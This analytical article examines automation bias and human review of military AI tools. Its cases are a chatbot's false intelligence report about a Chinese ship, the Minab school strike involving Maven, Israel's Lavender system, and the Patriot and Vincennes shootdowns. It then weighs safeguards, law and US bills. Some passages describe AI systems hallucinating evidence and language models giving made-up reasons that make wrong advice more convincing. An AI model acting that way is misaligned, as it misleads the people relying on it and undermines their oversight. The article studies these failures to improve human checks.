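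One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. Suppose a manifest lists ring magnets, which manufacturers put in both loudspeakers and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A chatbot might misread them as centrifuge parts, or add centrifuge parts that weren't on the manifest. An analyst could catch the invented entry by rereading the manifest, but it would take someone who knows about magnets to catch the misreading.

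A late check by officials stopped the operation, but none of the published accounts explains why they decided to look again. If a rule required them to trace the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though very late; but the next false report might get through if somebody merely happened to be suspicious this time. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through earlier, or whether the analyst knew about the error. TechRadar's headline also turned the weapons components into "nuclear arms on board", a small example of how rewriting can change a claim.

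One of CNN's sources said this was not the only hallucination since such tools had spread through the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, and some older officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. These are impressions, with no count of errors or comparison with the mistakes analysts make without AI.

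Different parts of the government also use different tools and safety standards, and they share no standard for verifying the results, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. A commander who receives a report from another headquarters may therefore not know what checks it required. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report in that incident as formatted like any other.

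If CNN's account is right, the model failed at step 2 and the operator at step 3, when the analyst did not notice the error. Procedure failed too, because the report reached commanders without anyone tracing its main claim to the evidence. Nobody has suggested that the data in the manifest were wrong. Tempo may have contributed, but the sources' complaints about speed are general and do not show that this analyst was rushed.

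### Three light checks and one careful one

A second check is less useful when the person doing it assumes that somebody else has already looked. In an invented example, three desks in turn carefully check a list of 1,000 proposed targets, ten of them faulty. If each desk catches 80 per cent of the faults that reach it, an average of 0.08 faulty targets per list get past all three.

But the second desk receives only two faults among 992 targets. Finding each one would take its officers about 83 hours of checking, so they could reasonably decide to spend the time on something else. The first desk may also check lightly, because two more desks will see the list. If each of the three catches only 20 per cent of the faults it receives, about five of the original ten get through, compared with two if a single desk caught 80 per cent.

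The desks also need different sources of information. If all three check a building's purpose in the same database, and its entry is ten years out of date, they will all approve it however carefully they read.

### Two minutes per target

Software that proposes more targets leaves less time to check each one, unless the headquarters adds reviewers. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, puts the Maven Smart System's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026).

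The table applies those figures to a hypothetical team of 20 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, for a daily total of 9,600 minutes. The lowest row uses the Iran campaign's average pace, calculated from the Pentagon count of 13,000 strikes in 38 days that Kane and Chaudhry cite.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target for 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 105 |
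| 1,000 | 9.6 | 21 |
| 342 | 28 | 8 |

The first two rows show how much the software could process, which may be far more than anyone meant to attack. Strike counts also differ from target counts, since one target may need several strikes. Staff can prepare a list before a war begins, so they can have more than a day to work on it. But an average understates the pace on the busiest days, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this campaign.

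The time available also determines what a reviewer can find. An officer can check in two minutes whether the coordinates match the building in a picture. Finding out whether the building is still used for the same purpose may require newer images, other databases and a call to another agency.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, though he had little information on why the software had chosen them. This is one man's story, and it doesn't include how many of the targets were wrong. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI.

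### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A letter to the Pentagon that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released in July refers to reports of at least 175 deaths.

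Outsiders can check some of the facts. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had walls and entrances separating it from the neighbouring military base. A picture from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

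The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights.

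Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation and spoke to Bloomberg are the main source for what happened inside the headquarters. In the version of the story that the Los Angeles Times published, they describe a series of smaller failures.

The main military intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a separate, unconnected system. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such a list, which includes assessing how each target fits the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes.

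The officials said some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told the reporters that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its faults, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, some users assumed the software was checking the records, while its supplier considered this the government's job. The analyst in 2019 may also have thought that writing down the changes was enough to get the records corrected.

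Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but they did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams across several parts of the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided to leave the team out of the planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian casualties in Iran and Yemen.

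No published finding establishes that an AI model mistook the school for a barracks or chose to attack it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people made the final decision about what to strike. Preliminary findings that CNN reported in March suggested a problem with the data. According to Air Force Times, Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the coordinates. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship instead described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data.

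A similar disaster happened without modern AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not contain the embassy's current address. An outdated record can therefore pass several checks in a paper process as well as in a computerised one.

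That is a good reason to doubt that Maven was necessary for the Minab strike, but the software could still have made it more likely. If one record in 200 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains about five wrong sites, even if the software sorts and ranks it perfectly. Staff who spend hours on each part of the list have more chances to notice one. Commanders could have used the hours Maven saved to look at new pictures of each site. According to the officials, the administration instead demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

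In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, holds the command responsible and sees no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He adds that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of targeting specialists would make a headquarters depend more on its software, whatever its quality.

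The evidence is strongest for a data failure, because commercially available images show the physical changes. If the 2019 note never reached the main database, as the officials say, procedure failed too. The officials also blame tempo and over-reliance on Maven. They were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot yet check their account. There is no public evidence that the model itself malfunctioned.

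After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Officials told reporters that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the Pentagon's report on the strike, which had been nearly complete for months, until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

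### Lavender and the Gospel

In the officials' account of Minab, staff expected a tool to do more than it did. Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe commanders who knew a tool's error rate and accepted it.

Israel's army has publicly described the Gospel, a system it has used to recommend buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call revealed Lavender, which marks people rather than buildings, using interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

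According to those officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. The army checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

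A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. That figure is an extrapolation, not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. If the sample contained 300 people, its margin of error alone would put the total between about 2,400 and 5,000. The rate also depends on who counted as a member. One source told +972 that the people who trained the system had included civil defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives.

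One officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Checking for a man's voice or name could catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but it couldn't distinguish a fighter from a male cousin who had inherited his phone.

The army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 conference talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders. The talk makes the broadest form of the denial harder to accept, but it doesn't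 confirm the error rate or the 20 seconds.

Later reporting supported parts of the account. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior Israeli commanders had argued over whether officers were checking the machine's recommendations closely enough, and that internal audits had found that language software processed Arabic slang incorrectly. That month The New York Times reported that the army had loosened its rules at the start of the war, allowing mid-ranking officers to order strikes expected to endanger up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

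If +972's sources are right, the model made the initial errors, and officers missed them because they were working quickly under a procedure that allowed them to spend just 20 seconds on a name. Retraining officers to trust the model less would have changed little while commanders wanted hundreds of targets and had already accepted the error rate.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can recommend targets to its crew or fire at them automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Unlike the newer cases, these shootdowns led to published official findings.

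On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because its designers had wanted to cover many types. The battery's crew also received no reply from the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio device that answers a coded challenge. The board thought the device had probably lost power.

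The crew had about one minute to decide. They were operating on their own and some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In his book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a headquarters ordered its batteries to make their launchers ready. One battery was in automatic mode, so readying its launchers started an engagement that neither the headquarters nor the crew intended.

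A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the Patriot units, which numbered up to 60, had observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a mistake that occurred once in a million observations would therefore be likely to happen during the war.

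Every stage of the decision process failed in at least one of these incidents. The classification rules were too broad, the identification data were missing, and the crew had a minute to decide. But the largest error was procedural, because the army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks and then sent them to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

A more recent shootdown also began with missing data. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been out for about three hours that evening, and people on the ship thought all the aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship targeted two jets, which its display listed as unknown. Navy investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification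 friend or foe (IFF) system were working.

Word of the error also spread slowly. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that a supposed cruise missile was now marked as friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire.

### What the crew of the Vincennes rejected

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation, including Kahn and colleagues, contrast the case with Patriot and describe the shootdown as a disaster that happened because people did not believe the machine. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry supports a narrower claim.

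The ship's Aegis combat system recorded correct data. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and sending a civilian IFF code. The crew, not Aegis, was responsible for identifying the aircraft, and they misread or misreported the data they needed to do so. They did not reject a recommendation from the system to hold fire.

The mistake then spread from one person to the next. An operator reported a military IFF code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably picked up the code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Crew members repeated the F-14 label over the ship's internal circuits. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it; the airliner had taken off late. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged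 him, but it remained labelled as an F-14.

Crew members also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system showed it above 12,000 feet and still climbing. A later study at the Naval Postgraduate School suggests that they may have been looking at another aircraft's data. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

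The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain fired on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort what they saw. The main failures therefore came from the operators and the pace of events, while the sensor data were sound.

The large screens in front of the captain made the operators' job harder because they showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, somebody had to read its altitude from a smaller screen, remember the number and compare it with the next reading. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

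## Measures against over-reliance and the evidence for them

The Vincennes investigators recommended redesigning displays, which is one way to help a crew catch errors. Other measures against over-reliance include restricting where staff use a tool, training them, and giving them more time. The most direct military evidence comes from experiments with cadets and surveys of officials. Much of the other evidence comes from medicine, aviation and driving.

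Requiring a person to approve each decision is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that it creates a false sense of security and that human control can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore advises that "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch. But engineers can establish that the computer does this better because catapult launches are brief and much the same each time, which is true of few decisions in a headquarters.

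### Limiting a tool to the conditions it was tested for

CSET advises commanders to authorise a tool for particular times, places and purposes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax as the situation changes. For example, an order might allow the launcher-finding tool over desert in clear weather but require staff to switch it off in snow.

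ARI, a US advocacy group, describes a case where such a limit would have helped. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on pictures taken during the war in Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. Satellite pictures of Ukraine then had to be added to its training data. A short test before the tool was used in a new region would have revealed the problem.

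The limits have to depend on things staff can observe. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that generally no tools yet exist to warn operators when an AI output is more likely to be wrong. Staff can easily check the weather, the region and the type of camera, but they may not notice a new camouflage pattern. Chatbots are also hard to limit because they will attempt almost any task. Probasco and colleagues are wary of products that resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy" and want developers to restrict language models to a defined set of tested tasks.

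Checking the conditions takes a few minutes per shift. Switching the tool off takes much more time because staff then have to do its work by hand. A headquarters that has dismissed most of its planners may not have enough staff for this, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a tool can lose the skill to work without it. The argument for limits is based on how tools fail in unfamiliar conditions, but Probasco and colleagues do not report a trial of the limits.

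### Showing the evidence and the uncertainty

Rather than have a tool display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. This wording can prompt an officer to ask which indicators the tool used and how many past cases there were. The number of cases matters because nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to almost 100, while for 900 out of 1,000 the range is only about 88 to 92.

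The new wording does not make the number more accurate. If insurgents have learned to fake the indicators, past cases are a poor guide however the screen presents them. Probasco and colleagues recommend the wording without testing it on users. Researchers could test it by giving each version to half of a group of officers, including some false alerts, and comparing how often each half acted on true and false alerts.

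A targeting screen could show the date of the newest image an analyst had checked for each site, which staff could read in seconds. At Minab, an old date might have prompted someone to look again. Examining the images takes minutes, so staff under pressure may skip it unless a procedure requires it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Analysts who record their own answer before seeing the software's have to examine the image properly. They may also find launchers that the software missed, because its yellow boxes have not drawn their attention elsewhere.

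The drone and aircraft experiments cannot show how much it helps people to answer before seeing the machine's advice, because all the participants did so. They do show that this safeguard is not sufficient, since many participants still abandoned a correct answer when the machine disagreed. A first answer probably protects people better when they can check it, as the West Point cadets could. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to show some participants the advice before they answer and others after.

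Analysts who judge each picture before seeing the tool's answer also lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. At a minute each, 1,000 pictures take almost 17 hours. Judging only a random tenth of them this way takes 100 minutes and still gives the unit a regular estimate of how often the tool and the analyst disagree.

Making a plan by hand to compare with the software's is less practical when the plan is large, for example a schedule for 200 aircraft. Planners could instead write down the two or three things a good plan must include, such as enough tankers for the longest mission, and check the software's plan for those first.

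### Explanations

Explanations meant to help officers spot bad advice can also make it more convincing. Probasco and colleagues note that language models can generate made-up reasons that match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that such explanations can make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. That research was about human-AI teams in general, not military staff.

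Accepting more wrong advice doesn't always lower overall accuracy. If explanations made the operator in the earlier example behave like the trusting one, combined accuracy would rise slightly with a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time. But if snow cut the tool's accuracy to 70 per cent, the explanations would lower combined accuracy from 72.5 to 70.8 per cent, because they would make the operator more trusting but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

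An explanation is more useful if it gives the officer something to check. "This vehicle is a launcher because it has launch rails" is only a claim, but a mark around the supposed rails lets the officer see whether they are there. The readable reasoning records that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose could also help investigators find where an error began, even if the officer had no time to read them.

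### Training, with mistakes included

Kahn argues that armed forces may be able to manage AI risks better than companies do, because they can control how their users train and work. CSET wants operators to study a tool's limits and practise with it, and to pass an examination if they use it in lethal operations. It also recommends certifying whole units regularly and giving each unit a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, to record and report mistakes. Probasco and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already had a programme to qualify users, but they gave no results from it.

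Commanders need training too. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A commander who has seen a tool fail in testing may be less likely to demand that staff approve its output in seconds.

The best military evidence on short training comes from Friedman's survey of officials, in which two minutes of reading about overconfidence slightly improved their scores. The officials were judging statements without a tool, so the result may not apply to automation bias. The West Point comparison of cadets with civilians cannot show whether training reduces that bias, because the two groups differed in much more than training.

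If a tool is right 99 per cent of the time, an exercise with 200 recommendations will contain about two mistakes, too few for trainees to learn what mistakes look like. Instructors could plant 20 deliberate errors. They should also count how many correct recommendations a trainee rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

This exercise would take each trainee almost seven hours at two minutes per recommendation. A trainee who caught 12 of the 20 planted errors would have an estimated detection rate of 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so one exercise is enough to identify a very poor reviewer but not to rank two similar ones. The trainee may also check less carefully later, when real mistakes are a tenth as common. Planting errors during operations could keep people alert, but the software would have to remove every planted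 target before an order reached a weapon.

### Labels that survive rewriting

In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, a chatbot's conclusion reached commanders in an ordinary intelligence report. A label could have shown them where the conclusion came from. To be useful, a label has to stay attached to the claim when somebody copies the claim into a summary, a briefing slide or an order. It should also include the model's name, its sources and whether a person checked the claim against them.

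In the earlier example of 100 reports, on average the 90 from ordinary analysis contain 1.8 wrong reports and the ten from a chatbot contain two. If the chatbot reports are labelled and each check takes half an hour, a commander's staff can check those ten in five hours and cover more than half the expected errors. Without labels, they would need 50 hours to check all 100.

The "AI-assisted" label becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If analysts used a chatbot to correct spelling in 95 of 100 reports, the label would appear on nearly all of them. To be informative, it would have to distinguish using AI to correct a sentence from using it to draw a conclusion.

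People respond to labels, sometimes more than they should, as the cadets did when a note described an adviser as extensively tested. The label "checked by an analyst" could have the same effect on a commander if the analyst spent only ten seconds checking. The cadet experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it tested a description of the adviser, not an AI label passing through several documents.

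### A second source

A second source helps if it is unlikely to repeat the tool's mistake. Suppose a tool and a human informant each misjudge 10 per cent of sites. If their errors are independent, both misjudge about 1 per cent of sites. But if half the tool's errors come from an old database that the informant's handler also uses, both misjudge about 5.5 per cent. A second language model may be an even weaker check if it was trained on much the same texts and is given the same reports.

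Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may check less themselves if they believe that software "already cross-checks everything". Some of the officials who described the Minab strike reported a similar expectation. A tool should therefore list the sources it compared, so that two reports copied from one original do not look like confirmation.

Settling disagreements takes up most of the extra time. With 1,000 sites and independent errors, the informant would dispute 90 of the tool's 900 right answers and 90 of its 100 wrong ones. If staff took half an hour to settle each of these 180 disputes, they would need 90 hours. New satellite pictures could settle some disputes faster, but a satellite may not pass over the site for hours.

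### Minimum time and enough reviewers

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form a basic understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. Its sources for these times include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task of looking up at a road differs from that of an officer who has to find out what a building is used for.

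The 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which ARI uses to support its case, also show the rule's limits. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds according to ARI and about a minute according to the British inquiry, but more than five seconds in either case. The exemption for urgent defensive systems might cover Patriot anyway.

A five-second rule would have even less effect in a headquarters. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was already taking four times that long. The table shows how much work longer minimums would require, based on the average of 342 strikes a day in the Iran campaign and the 1,000 targets of its first day. It assumes one target per strike and reviewers who work eight hours a day.

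| Minimum review per target | Hours for 342 targets | Reviewers | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 1.9 | 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 2 | 33 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 57 | 8 | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 342 | 43 | 1,000 | 125 |

A minimum review time does not ensure that an officer examines the target, because the officer could wait ten minutes and then click "accept". The rule would work better if the officer also had to enter information that required a check, such as the date of the latest picture and the building's current use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, with one named person accountable for each engagement. If each target needed four ten-minute reviews, 342 targets a day would require 29 reviewers.

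A headquarters could also limit the software to as many recommendations as its staff can check. The software could hold back the lowest-priority targets instead of presenting all of them for a quick glance.

### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. These duties apply to the people who plan and order the attack, whatever software they use.

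How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible in the circumstances, not on a fixed error rate or number of minutes. A crew with an incoming missile on its screen may therefore do less checking than a staff with a week to study a building. If a tool saves a staff ten hours, more verification becomes feasible, and it is harder to justify not getting a new picture of the site.

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information on a tool's training, testing and risks to meet this standard. A commander who knows that a tool fails over snow would find it hard to defend relying on it there. The decision might be easier to defend if the commander had never received the test results, but the people who withheld them would then have to explain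 why.

States that are party to the protocol must also review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Article 36. Trabucco and Larsen discuss whether this covers decision-support tools, which recommend attacks but do not carry them out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making legal reviews of these tools mandatory for the Pentagon.

### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration covers more than weapons, but it is not legally binding and does not specify what the training should contain.

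Kahn reports that the draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons also mentions automation bias. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028, according to *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that summarises reports from Reuters, the Guardian and others. The chair had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, but some countries rejected the word "negotiate". The United States had wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Any instrument will need consensus and may not be binding.

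Even a strong treaty on these weapons might not cover a headquarters tool that only makes recommendations, because an officer still makes the final decision. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that opened a separate discussion of military AI. The resolution has a wider scope but does not bind states.

### The American bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

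- people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- the Pentagon's operational test office must check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt;
- a central repository must record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository would help most in measuring over-reliance. If reports included near misses, investigators could learn from wrong targets that officers rejected as well as from those that aircraft struck. The committee gave the testing task to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds. Its text would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

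The committee's text mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, and adds supervision requirements but sets no minimum review time.

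None of this was law in late November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong rules in the final bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the committees, by then under Democratic control, have to start again.

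### Does slower review cost lives?

Supporters of faster decisions argue that delay can also be deadly. A launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a city or a friendly base an hour later. ARI, which wants a legal minimum for human decisions, accepts that the side that can observe, decide and act faster has an advantage. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information to decide, and that waiting for more than 70 per cent often makes the decision too late.

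Critics reply that striking quickly has little value if the weapons hit the wrong targets. A missile that hits a farm truck can't be used against a launcher, and civilian deaths may turn allies and local people against the force that fired it. The enemy can also exploit hurried approval by putting out decoys. Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should match the quality of the process and the risk involved.

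Whether to review an alert before striking depends heavily on how long the target will stay in place. Suppose 90 per cent of a tool's launcher alerts are correct and the rest are triggered by farm trucks. Destroying a launcher prevents a loss of 10 units, while hitting a truck causes a loss of 50. A ten-minute review catches 70 per cent of the trucks and never rejects a launcher. An immediate strike gains 4 units on average, while a strike after review gains 7.5 if the launcher is certain to stay. The review is the better choice as long as the chance that the launcher leaves during those ten minutes is below about 39 per cent. If the commander counts hitting a truck as a loss of only 10, that threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

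The argument for haste is much weaker for buildings, because they cannot move. It could still hold if the people or weapons inside were about to leave, or if the attack had to take many sites by surprise at once. But staff can often verify fixed targets before a war begins, as they could have done at Minab.

Speed also helps little when something else limits the attack. Software that proposes 5,000 targets a day does not provide more aircraft or missiles to strike them. The eight reviewers in the table could have spent ten minutes on each check without delaying any flights, if they had started early enough.

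Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want faster planning and expect to save time mostly on scheduling, copying and formatting. They add that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the forces also change who decides, who validates and how people oversee the system. A headquarters could spend part of the saved time on verification and still finish earlier than before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see how quickly the software works may expect human judgment to speed up too, and cut the people and time that judgment needs.
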